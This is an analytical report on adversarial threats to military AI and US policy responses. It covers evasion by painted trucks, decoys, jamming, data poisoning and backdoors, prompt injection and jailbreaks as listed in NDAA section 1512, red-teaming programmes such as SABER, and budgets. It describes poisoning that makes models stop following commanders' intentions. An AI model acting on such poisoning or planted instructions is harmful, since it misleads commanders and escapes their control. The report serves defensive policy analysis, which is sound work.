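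Steffan Watkins, a researcher who tracks aircraft, gave CNN another explanation, that the tyres could stop fragments from a warhead exploding above the plane. A NATO military official told CNN that the alliance believed the tyres were meant to protect against drones, but did not know whether they would have any effect. Later events have not settled the matter. The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy* says that Ukrainian drones destroyed at least four Tu-22M bombers at Belaya air base in Siberia on 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web. *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*, from the popular technology site SlashGear, says that tyres did not help in that operation because of the way Ukraine carried it out, but that they might still confuse a missile.

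Painted trucks are a clearer case. From late May 2026, as Ukraine expanded its drone strikes on supply routes, pro-Russian bloggers posted photographs of military trucks painted in black and white stripes. One caption, quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), called the paint an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones. Newdick also concluded in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (2026) that the paint was apparently aimed at machine vision.

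If so, the stripes are an evasion attack, probably the best-documented one in any war. But nothing public suggests that anyone computed the pattern from a model, and nobody appears to have published how many painted and unpainted trucks the drones hit. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) points out that people still fly battlefield drones remotely. A pilot may well find a zebra-striped truck easier to spot than a green one.

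If the stripes work, it is probably because the model wasn't trained on images of striped trucks. Todd Humphreys of the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory says in its *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that any one paint scheme would soon stop working, because engineers can retrain the model on thousands of images of painted vehicles. How soon depends on how often one side repaints and how quickly the other retrains. If Russia repaints its trucks every 30 days and Ukraine needs ten days to retrain, each pattern works for a third of the time. If retraining takes longer than 30 days, Ukraine never catches up. Moore gave the example of a command that waits six months for a new model, only for the enemy to replace the tyres with something else the next day. Her host, Gregory Allen, cited a colleague's view that models in Ukraine have to change every week because Russian tactics do.

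Central Command responded with a competition called Desert Sentry. About 100 companies applied, and the command chose five. Their software was supposed to let users label new images and retrain a model without an engineer. Moore wanted this because enemies had started covering equipment with tarpaulins and using different vehicles. The same tool would also help against an adversarial patch, but only after someone had noticed the patch.

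### Decoys and jamming

Russia has also painted silhouettes of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, next to the real ones, and a submarine silhouette with a false sail at a naval base. Both sides use physical decoys, and by 2024 Ukraine had used more of them, according to The War Zone. General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, said an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough. A good decoy now has to imitate an aircraft's signature on various sensors and the routine activity around it, which makes it more expensive.

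A decoy only has to work until the enemy fires. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) reports that the US Navy has shot down $2,000 Houthi drones in the Red Sea with $2 million missiles. Those drones were real weapons, but the difference in cost would be the same for a $2,000 decoy that drew such a missile. Even if only one decoy in 100 does so, the attacker spends $200,000 and the defender $2 million. The attacker does not need to know anything about the defender's model, and the decoy may fool people as well.

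This report's main source on jamming is Kunertova (2026), *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for NATO's chief scientist and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It describes GPS jamming and communications blackouts as a regular part of combat in Ukraine but gives no figures for the losses they cause. A jammer needs power, has a limited range, and cannot cut off a drone that uses no radio link. Its operators also have to know a good deal about the signals they want to block.

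To resist jamming, engineers are building drones that navigate by comparing images from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images. Some also recognise targets on board. The better these drones resist jamming, the more an enemy gains by fooling their cameras, which makes such attacks more likely. Spending only on defences against jamming could therefore leave a force more exposed to adversarial paint and patches than before.

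### Intruders and breakdowns

Hackers have attacked governments for decades, but with fewer military results than many people expected. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known operations have mostly fallen short of strategic goals. He attributes this mainly to a shortage of experts, which he expects AI to ease.

Saltini (2024) argues in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* that the barriers are already low. Attacking an AI system often takes less expertise than building one, she says, and armed groups and poorer states such as North Korea could do it. But she gives no example of an intruder altering a military model, and Kunertova says a hacker needs intelligence beforehand to find the right dataset or computing centre. The public record fits Sulmeyer's view better than Saltini's, though if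 he is right about AI, that record will become a poor guide.

Equipment also breaks down without enemy action, as when US Navy drone boats idled in 2025. Speakers at the CSIS event described more mundane troubles. Sand gets into helicopter engines, melts and hardens into glass when the engine cools. Moisture and sand scatter light, which confuses optical sensors, and computers switched off in the Pacific's humid air collect condensation. Alex Miller, the Army chief of staff's technology adviser, recalled a base in Afghanistan where the "incoming" alarm sounded about two seconds after the defences had shot the projectile down. Engineers know such faults will occur and can find most of them by using the equipment where it will serve.

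Software mistakes also belong in this ranking, as the false report about a Chinese ship showed. An older white paper by Peter Eckersley, covered in ITPro's *Systems 'attacking each other by accident' the greatest risk of military AI*, ranked accidental clashes between automated systems above deliberate attacks, though this was a forecast rather than a count of incidents.

In interviews and a closed workshop, Kunertova asked experts how an enemy would most probably attack military AI. They named four actions:

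- blinding the sensors on surveillance platforms
- spreading false information that fits no pattern the software knows
- cutting undersea cables
- spying on suppliers' laboratories

None of these requires a pattern computed against a fielded model, although stolen weights would help an enemy make one. The experts also considered people the weakest part of an AI system, ahead of data and algorithms, because people fall for phishing and lose skills they no longer practise. They thought computing hardware was the least vulnerable.

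### Silence as evidence

No government or independent investigator appears to have publicly confirmed a computed attack on a fielded weapon. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the public would be to hear of one. If an analyst initially sees a 20 per cent chance that some army has used such an attack, and a 90 per cent chance that the news would get out, the lack of confirmation should lower that estimate to about 2 per cent. If the news had only a 10 per cent chance of getting out, the estimate should fall only to about 18 per cent.

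The second assumption is closer to the truth for most attacks, because both sides prefer secrecy and the victim may never find out. Painted vehicles are an exception, since bloggers photographed the striped trucks almost as soon as they appeared. A lack of reports is therefore better evidence that large printed patches are not in use than that models are not being poisoned, because poisoning leaves nothing to photograph.

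Even a photograph would not show how someone designed the pattern. Some of the Russian trucks had swirling geometric shapes instead of stripes, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026). Either a soldier or a computer program could have designed those shapes. To find out which, an investigator would probably need the designer's files, or would have to test whether the pattern fools a particular model much more often than other bold patterns do.

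### Loss avoided per unit of cost

A ministry can compare these dangers by estimating how much loss each unit of spending would prevent:

R = p · (s₀ − s₁) · L / C

Here p is the probability that an enemy attempts the attack within a given period, say a year. An attempt succeeds with probability s₀ without the protection and s₁ with it. L is the loss from a successful attack, and C is the cost of the protection. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works.

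| Attack | Attempt (p) | Success before (s₀) | Success after (s₁) | Loss (L) | Cost (C) | Return (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Decoy | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 60 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Jamming | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 80 | 10 | 1.44 |
| Poisoned model | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 400 | 1 | 4.0 |

For the poisoned model, 0.02 × 0.5 × 400 ÷ 1 gives 4.0. Poisoning ranks first despite being unlikely to be attempted, because a successful attack would be very harmful and protection is cheap and effective. The order changes if the attacks are ranked by the average damage they do to an unprotected force (p × s₀ × L), which is 36 for jamming, 19.2 for decoys, 5.6 for poisoning and 1 for patches. A commander concerned with damage should therefore worry most about jamming, even though an official with one unit of money left should spend it on protecting the training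 data.

Poisoning ranks first on an assumed 2 per cent annual chance of an attempt (p = 0.02), but nobody knows the true figure. If p is 0.005, the return falls to 1.0 and poisoning drops to third, behind jamming and decoys. Experience would take very long to show which figure is right. Even a force that detected every attempt would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing none in ten years if p were 0.02, and a 95 per cent chance if p were 0.005.

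The patch's last place is also uncertain. Its return would match that of jamming if p were about 0.29. If the painted trucks mean that attempts to fool machine vision have become common, p might be 0.5 and the return 2.5, which would put patches second. But the trucks carry ordinary paint, and a ministry would first have to find out whether protection against patches also works against paint.

#### Limits of the formula

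Ranking projects by return per unit of spending is also misleading when a ministry cannot buy part of a project. With a budget of 10, an official who works down the list spends 1 on protection against poisoning, cannot then afford the jamming project, and spends 6 on protection against decoys and patches, avoiding a total loss of 9.3. Spending all 10 on protection against jamming would avoid 14.4. With a budget of 11, the official can buy protection against both poisoning and jamming and avoid 18.4.

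Some measures protect against several attacks. If the 4 units spent on decoys paid for a rapid retraining system that also matched the patch project's protection against patches, it would avoid losses of 5.3 instead of 4.8, a return of about 1.3, and make the patch project unnecessary. Ordinary failure fits the same formula, with p set to 1 because the equipment is in use anyway. Cutting a failure rate from 10 to 5 per cent, with a loss of 60 and a cost of 2, returns 1.5, slightly more than the jamming project. These figures are also invented, but they show why reliability work can compete with protection against an enemy.

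### Disputed estimates

Experts who disagree about priorities mostly disagree about which values to put into such a formula. Zhang and colleagues, in RAND's 2022 report, argue for low values of p and s₀. They think hiding an object from a model takes too much knowledge and too many favourable conditions, and that an opponent can usually get the same result with cheaper, ordinary methods. The tyres and stripes support this view so far, since neither requires access to a model.

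The best reply to Zhang and colleagues is that their RAND study of hiding covers only the patch row of the table and leaves out poisoning, which has the highest return in the table. The attacker's costs may also have fallen since 2022. If AI relieves the shortage of expert hackers, as Sulmeyer expects, it could also relieve the shortage of people who can compute a good patch. The RAND study allows for this by advising the US Department of Defense to follow academic research on realistic attacks and to keep support teams that can respond quickly, which would cost far less than hardening every model.

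Three years earlier, two other RAND researchers were more worried. In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, Waltzman and Szayna (2019) want the department to deal with these weaknesses before it develops and fields a system. They argue that operators know what they tried to teach a model but cannot be sure what it learned, so nobody can remove every weakness. They also point to computer security, where the first emergency response team began work only after the Morris worm spread across the internet in November 1988, and a second worm a year later showed that such teams could not coordinate worldwide. In their view, the Pentagon was repeating the mistake, because the team it set up in 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence had no explicit mandate to detect or counter deception.

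Waltzman and Szayna's strongest argument for waiting is cost. If recording the source of training data costs 1 during development but 4 once the model is in service, the return in the table falls from 4.0 to 1.0, the same drop as if attempts were a quarter as common. The best reply is that a force that postpones a useful detector goes on missing the targets it would have found. Waltzman and Szayna also do not estimate how likely an attack is. A ministry could accept much of their advice without a long delay, because they also recommend a manual override and continued testing after a system enters service.

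Waltzman and Szayna's article opens with a story in which an enemy tricks the vision systems of American tanks into mistaking grenade flashes for cannon fire. The crews shoot at their own side two miles away, and the brigade loses six soldiers and ten vehicles. Waltzman and Szayna say the story draws on a real event, in which the tanks had no such systems. This also makes the comparison harder, because people were evidently able to make the mistake without the software. A fair estimate would count only the additional errors that the software causes.

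Kunertova argues that military AI creates no new kind of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, although the consequences grow as forces come to depend on it. She thinks the most plausible future is one in which careful computer security and a reliable power supply keep the danger manageable. If she is right, a ministry can protect its models mostly by extending work it already does.

Waltzman and Szayna had already given the best reply, which is that a model can go wrong without anyone breaching a computer. In one experiment, rotating a revolver in a scene made a vision system report a mousetrap. Security staff watching the network would have seen nothing unusual. Kunertova could answer that armies have always deceived sensors, and her study does include such deception among the dangers. Even if neither danger is new, a ministry has to put somebody in charge of both, because network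 staff do not usually inspect painted trucks and camouflage experts do not check training data.

### Crises and escalation

The largest disagreement is over L, the loss from a successful attack. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), published by RAND Europe for the British Foreign Office, considers how attacks on military AI could affect strategic stability, the condition in which rival powers have little reason to strike first or escalate. It argues that such attacks could affect the credibility of a state's threats, trust between states, and their ability to tell who did what. It also says that most research looks at the benefits of AI that works and pays little attention to what happens when an enemy disrupts it.

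Saltini had already described three ways an attack on conventional systems could lead to nuclear danger. First, false data in a surveillance system could reach the people responsible for nuclear weapons and convince them that an attack is coming. Second, a state that can blind its rival's systems, or fears that its own are vulnerable, may be tempted to strike first. Third, failures could spread through connected systems until a state can no longer defend itself by conventional means and considers a limited nuclear strike. The Institute for Security and Technology had also warned in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2024), after interviews and a table-top exercise, that poisoned data could lead to unintended escalation or leave leaders unable to decide.

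All of this could happen without AI in the nuclear systems themselves. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) says that AI elsewhere in the armed forces can shorten the time for decisions, and that recommendations nobody can explain may bias a leader towards acting. A planted falsehood is more dangerous when people have less time to check it.

The best counter-evidence comes from Kunertova's workshop. Participants discussed how NATO should respond to a lethal attack on the Baltic region by a swarm of AI-guided drones. They generally chose diplomacy and electronic warfare first, then conventional strikes, cyberattacks and energy weapons such as lasers. They thought a nuclear explosion to disable electronics was the least probable response and would be unacceptable over NATO territory. They considered the target, the physical damage and the casualties, and cared little whether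 the attackers had used AI.

However, that scenario concerned an attack by AI, whereas RAND Europe is worried about attacks on AI. Everybody can see the wreckage a swarm leaves, but when a surveillance system stops working, leaders have to guess what happened. Kunertova herself writes that losing a live picture during a crisis makes misjudgement more likely. She also finds that interference is hard to tell from a breakdown in a complex system.

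Suppose that in any week of a crisis a surveillance system has a 5 per cent chance of failing by itself and a 1 per cent chance of failing because of an enemy. A leader who assumed that a failure was an attack would be wrong about five times in six, and the tension of the crisis makes that assumption tempting. Making the system more reliable and its failures easier to diagnose would help even if no one ever attacked it.

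The formula works poorly for such extreme losses. For example, suppose an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being tried, and a protection that costs 1 cuts its probability of success from 1 to 0.5. If the loss is 10,000, the return is 0.5, well below that of jamming. If the loss is 1,000,000, the return is 50, far above any other. No experiment can show which loss is right, and RAND Europe's point that the danger has received little attention does not show that it is large.

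Kunertova's advice to prepare and rehearse backup systems depends less on such guesses. In the invented table, an unprotected force loses an average of 61.8 to the four attacks combined. A backup that halved the loss from each attack would save 30.9, so it would be a better choice than the jamming project if it cost less than about 21. If poisoning attempts were a quarter as frequent, that limit would fall only to 20. A backup that relied on the same radio link or poisoned data as the main system would prevent much less of the loss, so the ministry would have to test the backup with the main system switched off.

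## What threat assessments, strategies and laws put first

US threat assessments, strategies and laws treat attacks on military AI very differently. The intelligence agencies' annual assessment omits them, and the Pentagon's AI strategy treats delay as the greater danger. Congress, however, has named several such attacks in law and set deadlines for dealing with them.

### The 2026 threat assessment

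Each year the US intelligence agencies publish what they consider the most direct and serious threats to the country, mainly over the next 12 months. The March 2026 edition lists organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers and weapons of mass destruction as the top concerns for the American homeland (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). Later chapters cover technology, armed conflict, space, hacking and the regions of the world, but none of them mentions attacks on military AI.

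AI takes up about one of the 34 pages. Most of that page is about China's plan to overtake the United States as the leading AI power by 2030, the supply of advanced chips, and the use of AI to choose targets in recent wars. Its one specific warning is about "AI autonomy", meaning machines that act without enough human control, and not about enemies deceiving those machines.

The agencies report several rival dangers, including adversaries that are jamming US satellites and hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who pose "critical threats" to US networks. They expect the number of missiles that could strike the homeland to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They also note that some armies now mass-produce cheap weapons whose numbers make up for their simplicity.

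The omission is weak evidence that the agencies rank attacks on models below jamming and hacking, because they may discuss such attacks in classified reports or count them as hacking. For example, the assessment warns that North Korean IT workers get jobs at companies that don't know who they are, and that North Korea increasingly uses insiders to get around security. An insider at a company that labels training images could poison the data, although the assessment does not make that connection.

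A threat can also drop out of the assessment without becoming less dangerous. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the assessment's last three editions. AI has become much more prominent since 2024, but AI-generated disinformation, which officials discussed at length at the 2024 hearing, has almost disappeared. In the meantime, the Trump administration and its party dismantled much of the country's work against disinformation. The European Union's foreign policy chief was still warning about it in the week the 2026 edition came out.

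The assessment also does little to show whether the opponent wants to attack the system, which is the first question RAND would have an assessor ask. It describes Chinese and Russian hacking and China's ambitions in AI, but gives no sign that either country plans to deceive American models. The striped Russian trucks are more direct evidence of interest in deceiving models, though not American ones.

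Britain and NATO have sponsored studies that deal directly with such attacks, including those by RAND Europe and Kunertova. These studies describe the danger in much more detail than the American assessment, but they are research and advice, and no official has to act on them by a given date.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

The defence secretary issued an AI strategy in a memorandum on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). It argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its developers and users intend.

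The memorandum argues that commercial AI models improve so quickly that a force using one from last year is already behind. The United States has advantages in computing, private investment and data from two decades of military operations, but the memorandum says the data is useless if developers and operators cannot access it. The secretary wants units to try out AI tools, report back within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

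Several orders follow from this:

- The department's Chief Digital and AI Office must arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release.
- Any part of the department that refuses the office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- The office must measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Future funding will depend mainly on the figures for use and mission impact.

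The memorandum says little about security beyond that new data centres and AI agents should be secure and that data sharing has to follow security guidelines. It does not mention enemy attacks on the department's own models, though its classified annex may. Resistance to attack is not one of its two "primary" criteria for buying models, which are prompt delivery of new versions and objectivity. One of its seven flagship projects, Swarm Forge, will test ways of fighting "with and against" AI. If units in the project learn to deceive an opponent's models, they will probably also learn something about protecting their own.

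Rapid updates can be a defence because they would shorten the kind of six-month wait for a new model that worried Moore at Central Command. The memorandum also tells programme managers to buy systems whose parts other companies can replace, which would make it easier to remove a model that turned out to have a backdoor.

The memorandum lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, although these are the stages at which someone might find a backdoor. Waltzman and Szayna had urged the department to address such weaknesses before fielding a system.

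Both sides could be right about different systems. Suppose a new model brings a benefit g for each month of use, and a test delays it by t months. Let p be the probability that the model has a serious flaw, f the probability that the test finds it, and L the loss if nobody does. Testing before fielding pays if

p · f · L > g · t

With invented figures of g = 10, t = 1, f = 0.5 and L = 400, a month-long test is worth running if the chance of a serious flaw is above 5 per cent. A three-day test (t = 0.1) that finds only a tenth of the flaws is worth running if that chance is above 2.5 per cent. So even an official who thinks serious flaws are fairly rare may have reason to run a quick test, and a requirement for speed is a better reason to shorten tests than to skip them. The department plans to measure use, mission impact and speed, which would help it estimate g and t. It would also need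 red teams to estimate p and f, but the memorandum sets no measures for these.

A 30-day limit leaves time for some tests, such as giving a new chatbot several hundred documents with planted instructions and checking its answers, which a team could do in a few days. Inventing new attacks takes longer. In DARPA's SABER programme, which attacks vehicles and drones rather than chatbots, the red team gets two or three months to prepare each new round. If language models need a similar amount of time, the supplier may release another version before the red team has finished testing the last one.

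### Section 1512

Three weeks before the memorandum, Congress had given the department other instructions in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Two sections of the act deal with the security of military AI. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces both.

Under section 1512, the defence secretary must write and implement a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gives the threats that the policy must address:

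- malicious code hidden in a saved model file, which runs when someone loads the model (a "model serialization attack")
- tampering with a model
- leaks of data
- prompt injection
- model extraction, or copying a model by querying it
- jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions
- attacks through the supply chain

Nearly all of the seven listed threats come through a computer network, a file or a prompt. The list does not mention adversarial patches, painted vehicles or false radar echoes, but the section uses the word "include", so the department may add other threats. The department must also draw on security frameworks that industry recognises, and NIST's taxonomy, which covers evasion attacks in detail, would be an obvious choice.

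The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems, and training requirements for staff. It was due within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. By 31 August, the secretary also had to review the department's existing practices and report to the House and Senate armed services committees. The report must cover gaps, the risks from AI software that staff use with or without permission, and any further money or legal powers the department needs. Oddly, the policy was due 11 weeks before the report on gaps.

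The section does not require the department to publish the policy or the report, and it sets no penalty for missing a deadline. The main pressure to comply comes from the committees, which write the next year's defence bill and can add stricter terms.

### Section 1513 and contractors

Section 1512 sets requirements for the department itself, while Section 1513 is meant to cover the companies that build and host its models. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the secretary must first develop a framework of security standards covering insider threats, poisoned data, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft. The secretary must then amend the department's contract rules (the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement), or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the standards.

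If a company trains a vehicle detector for the department, the law covers the detector's weights, source code and training data, and the software used to test it. Once the contract rule exists, the company would have to protect all of these. The department would probably set the requirements by extending the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, its existing scheme for checking contractors' security. The NSA's advice on signed data and trusted sources could then become mandatory.

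The law sets no date for the framework or the contract rule. The only fixed deadline in section 1513 is for a progress update to Congress, also due on 16 June 2026. It therefore matters which section covers a threat. The statute names data poisoning only in section 1513, so the section 1512 policy due that June must address it only if it counts as a supply-chain attack. That is likely for a tampered model from a supplier but less clear for a web page that somebody edited. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) nevertheless lists data poisoning among the risks that the section 1512 policy must address.

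Section 1513 also requires the department to give priority to the most capable AI systems, which are of most interest to hackers, and to protect them about as well as its own national security systems. This favours large language models. A small detector on a drone is far less capable, but an enemy can recover it from a downed drone. Under the law, protection should also be proportional to the harm from theft or tampering, so the department could still protect the detector strongly.

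ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for section 1513, says it closes "a dangerous gap" in the protection of military AI. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) argues that both sections could help the department prepare for insiders and outsiders who poison a model's training data so that the model stops following its commanders' intentions. Apollo tests AI systems for that kind of misbehaviour, so it has an interest in more testing. But its argument connects the law to the January memorandum, because if an enemy can deliberately cause misalignment, accepting "imperfect alignment" may also mean accepting some successful attacks.

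In section 1513, Congress requires the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing down AI against the benefits of greater security when it writes the contract rule. The memorandum issued three weeks after the law passed already contained a general answer to how the two should be balanced.

The Barrier Removal Board can't waive section 1512, because it is a statute. But under the memorandum's wording, the board could presumably waive, for a particular programme, a requirement that the department writes into its own policy to comply with section 1512. Congress could prevent this by putting the most important tests into the law.

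Other parts of the act have mixed effects on security. The Congressional Research Service reports that section 1507 stops the secretary from abolishing certain cyber red teams without first giving Congress a certification. Section 1521 sets time limits for the officials who approve cloud software. Section 1532 bans models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek and AI that comes from several hostile countries, with exceptions for research and some operations. Compliance with the ban is easy to check, and the ban removes one possible source of backdoors, but it does not protect American models from poisoned web pages in their training data.

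Section 1533 sets up a team to write standards for assessing the department's models, including their security. According to Apollo, the department's chief digital and AI officer leads the team. The secretary has also ordered that officer's office to get new models to users within 30 days, so the office's two duties will conflict if an assessment takes longer than that.

### Bills on reporting incidents

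Few people learn about attacks on military AI, partly because victims have no general duty to report them. Members of both houses proposed changes in 2026.

The House proposal comes from a subcommittee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. According to the House Armed Services Committee, Section 1501 of the draft would create a programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the department. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley calls the programme the first of its kind. Staff and contractors could report any event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, foreseeably could cause it, or operates outside its approved limits. They could also report weaknesses before anyone has exploited them. The draft offers some protection to people who report, but Wiley finds other details vague.

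Such a programme would probably cover the false report about the Chinese ship, because the software could foreseeably have caused harm. The analyst would not have had to show that an enemy was involved, which matters because an attack often looks like an ordinary mistake at first. If the department collected reports of both, investigators could look for patterns, such as several errors that trace back to the same website.

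The draft still has to become law. The committee approved the wider bill on 4 June, as Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported, and the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. The House and Senate then have to agree on one text, and their negotiators can change or drop individual sections. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain in mid-November, because Democrats had won control of both houses from January. Congress was still negotiating the final version on 28 November, according to Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*

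Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a stricter bill, S. 4656, on 2 June. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would set reporting deadlines for companies that supply frontier models (the large, general-purpose models that the secretary designates as important to national security). They would have to report stolen weights, foreign spying, a compromised supply chain, or poisoned training data or document collections within 72 hours of discovering them. They would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability, such as a backdoor, or worrying behaviour by the model. The secretary would then have seven days to tell Congress.

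The deadlines run from discovery, so a company that never looks for a backdoor would have nothing to report. The reporting duty would not cover the maker of a small drone detector unless the secretary designated its model as a frontier model. If an analyst's chatbot misread a cargo manifest, the error might not count as an incident, because nobody had tampered with the system. The House programme would be broader, while the Senate bill sets deadlines for named companies and sends their reports to Congress.

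Gillibrand's bill also differs from the January memorandum on testing. Before the department used AI to support lethal targeting, an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to confirm in writing that realistic tests were complete, "including adversarial conditions where feasible". The words "where feasible" would let officials omit adversarial conditions if a test range was busy or a supplier refused access to its model. The department would also need a way to continue the mission if an attacker compromised the system, a requirement similar to Kunertova's advice on backups.

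A third bill, S. 4615 from the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), covers intelligence agencies and has several relevant headings. It would give the government's AI Security Center new functions, require clear labels on AI output used for targeting, and order research on accidental escalation. Such labels might have helped in the case of the Chinese ship. Another heading calls for research on "adversarial artificial intelligence systems", but this could mean an adversary's systems rather than attacks on American ones.

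### Who has to act, and by when

A danger is more likely to get attention if a document gives somebody a task and a date. Only some of these documents do.

| Document | Attacks on AI that it names | Who has to act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 threat assessment | None | Nobody | None |
| January 2026 memorandum | None | Several offices, mainly to speed up the use of AI | 30 to 180 days for many orders |
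| Section 1512 | Prompt injection, tampering, model extraction and others | Defence secretary | 16 June 2026 for the policy, 31 August 2026 for the report |
| Section 1513 | Data poisoning, tampering, theft | Defence secretary, then contractors | 16 June 2026 for an update, none for the framework or contract rule |
| S. 4656, if it becomes law | Poisoning, theft, backdoors and others | Suppliers of frontier models | 72 hours or seven days after discovery |

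The texts in the table mostly address attacks on files and networks. Stealing a model's weights would trigger duties under several of them, but painting a truck to fool a detector would trigger hardly any, because paint leaves the model and its data intact. An official could comply with every named item in sections 1512 and 1513 and still field a detector that misses striped vehicles.

This order of priorities may be right, since patches have done poorly in field trials and poisoning came first in the hypothetical comparison of returns. But there is no sign that Congress chose it for those reasons. More likely, the sections grew out of existing cybersecurity law, which deals with intruders and suppliers. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 bill would strengthen that link by creating an under secretary for cyber, information and networks. That official would be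 a natural choice to handle poisoned data, but not physical attacks such as painted trucks.

The stronger rules on physical deception are those for weapons. The Pentagon's directive of January 2023 already requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons against what an adversary might do. Because it is a department rule rather than a statute, the Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive it. It also doesn't apply to software like Maven that only advises people. S. 4656 would put a similar test into law for the few kinds of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon that it permits. They would have to work under "reasonably anticipated adversary countermeasures", and the bill does not qualify this requirement with "where feasible", as it does elsewhere. After the photographs from Ukraine, testers could hardly leave paint out of those countermeasures.

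## Where the money and staff go

The US Department of Defense needs money and model testers to carry out the duties Congress has set. Its budget documents show very large sums for AI and drones but hardly any identifiable as protection for AI. The office that checks weapons tests lost half its staff in 2025.

### The 2026 and 2027 budgets

The US fiscal year runs from October to September. Congress approved the defence appropriations for fiscal 2026 on 3 February 2026, four months into the fiscal year, according to the Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026). The figures for fiscal 2027 are only requests.

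The larger sums in the table come from the Department of War's *Overview* (2026). The figures for DARPA and the test office come from the department's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which lists research and testing money line by line. A dash means the overview's summary has no matching figure for 2026.

| | Fiscal 2026, approved | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| Total defence budget | $1,009.1 billion | $1,450.0 billion |
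| AI and linked command networks | – | $58.5 billion |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | – | $54.0 billion |
| Counter-drone work | – | $20.6 billion |
| Cyberspace activities | – | $20.5 billion |
| DARPA | $4.8 billion | $5.0 billion |
| SABER | no separate line | no separate line |
| Operational test office | $336.1 million | $112.4 million |

Nearly four fifths of the AI request, $46 billion, would pay for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers and data centres over several years. Maven and a related network for coordinating strikes would get $2.3 billion, and AI research would get $2.2 billion.

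Much of this money is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) divides the request into $1.1 trillion of discretionary money, which Congress approves every year, and $350 billion of mandatory money, which depends on a separate bill. The mandatory part includes the whole AI Arsenal and most of the money for drones and counter-drone work. Without that bill, the AI request shrinks to $12.5 billion, autonomous systems to $14.8 billion and counter-drone work to $6.2 billion. As of summer 2026, Congress had not passed the ordinary defence appropriations for 2027 either, according to the Congressional Research Service.

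The department also labels the same $20.6 billion in two ways. The overview lists it as counter-drone work, but the slides in the Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) list it as "other autonomous and remotely operated systems". Both documents put drones and counter-drone work together at a little over $74 billion, so the total is more reliable than the split.

### The share for AI security

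SABER, DARPA's red-team programme, is the clearest example of spending on attacks against military AI, but its cost does not appear in the R-1, where DARPA's lines have broad titles such as "Access and Awareness" and "Warfighting Performance". The programme's three public contracts total $12.6 million, or about $6.3 million a year over two years, but DARPA presumably also pays for test ranges, vehicles and perhaps other contractors.

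The share for AI security depends almost entirely on what else counts.

| What counts as AI security | Amount a year | Share of the 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| The three SABER contracts | $6.3 million | 0.0004% |
| SABER and the whole operational test office | $119 million | 0.008% |
| SABER, the test office and all cyberspace activities | $20.6 billion | 1.4% |

The last figure is more than 3,000 times the first, and neither is a good estimate. The test office spends most of its money on ordinary weapons such as ships and aircraft. The cyber money pays for attacks on enemy networks as well as defence. Most of that defence is unrelated to models, but some of it protects the servers that hold training data and weights, which is the usual defence against poisoning and theft.

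The SABER figure leaves out whatever the department spends in secret. In the R-1, classified programmes account for $58.7 billion of the $343.7 billion requested for research and testing, or 17 per cent. If 1 per cent of the classified money went to AI security, it would come to $587 million, about 93 times the yearly value of the SABER contracts. Weapons makers also pay for some security out of their own programme budgets. One per cent of the request for autonomous systems would be another $540 million.

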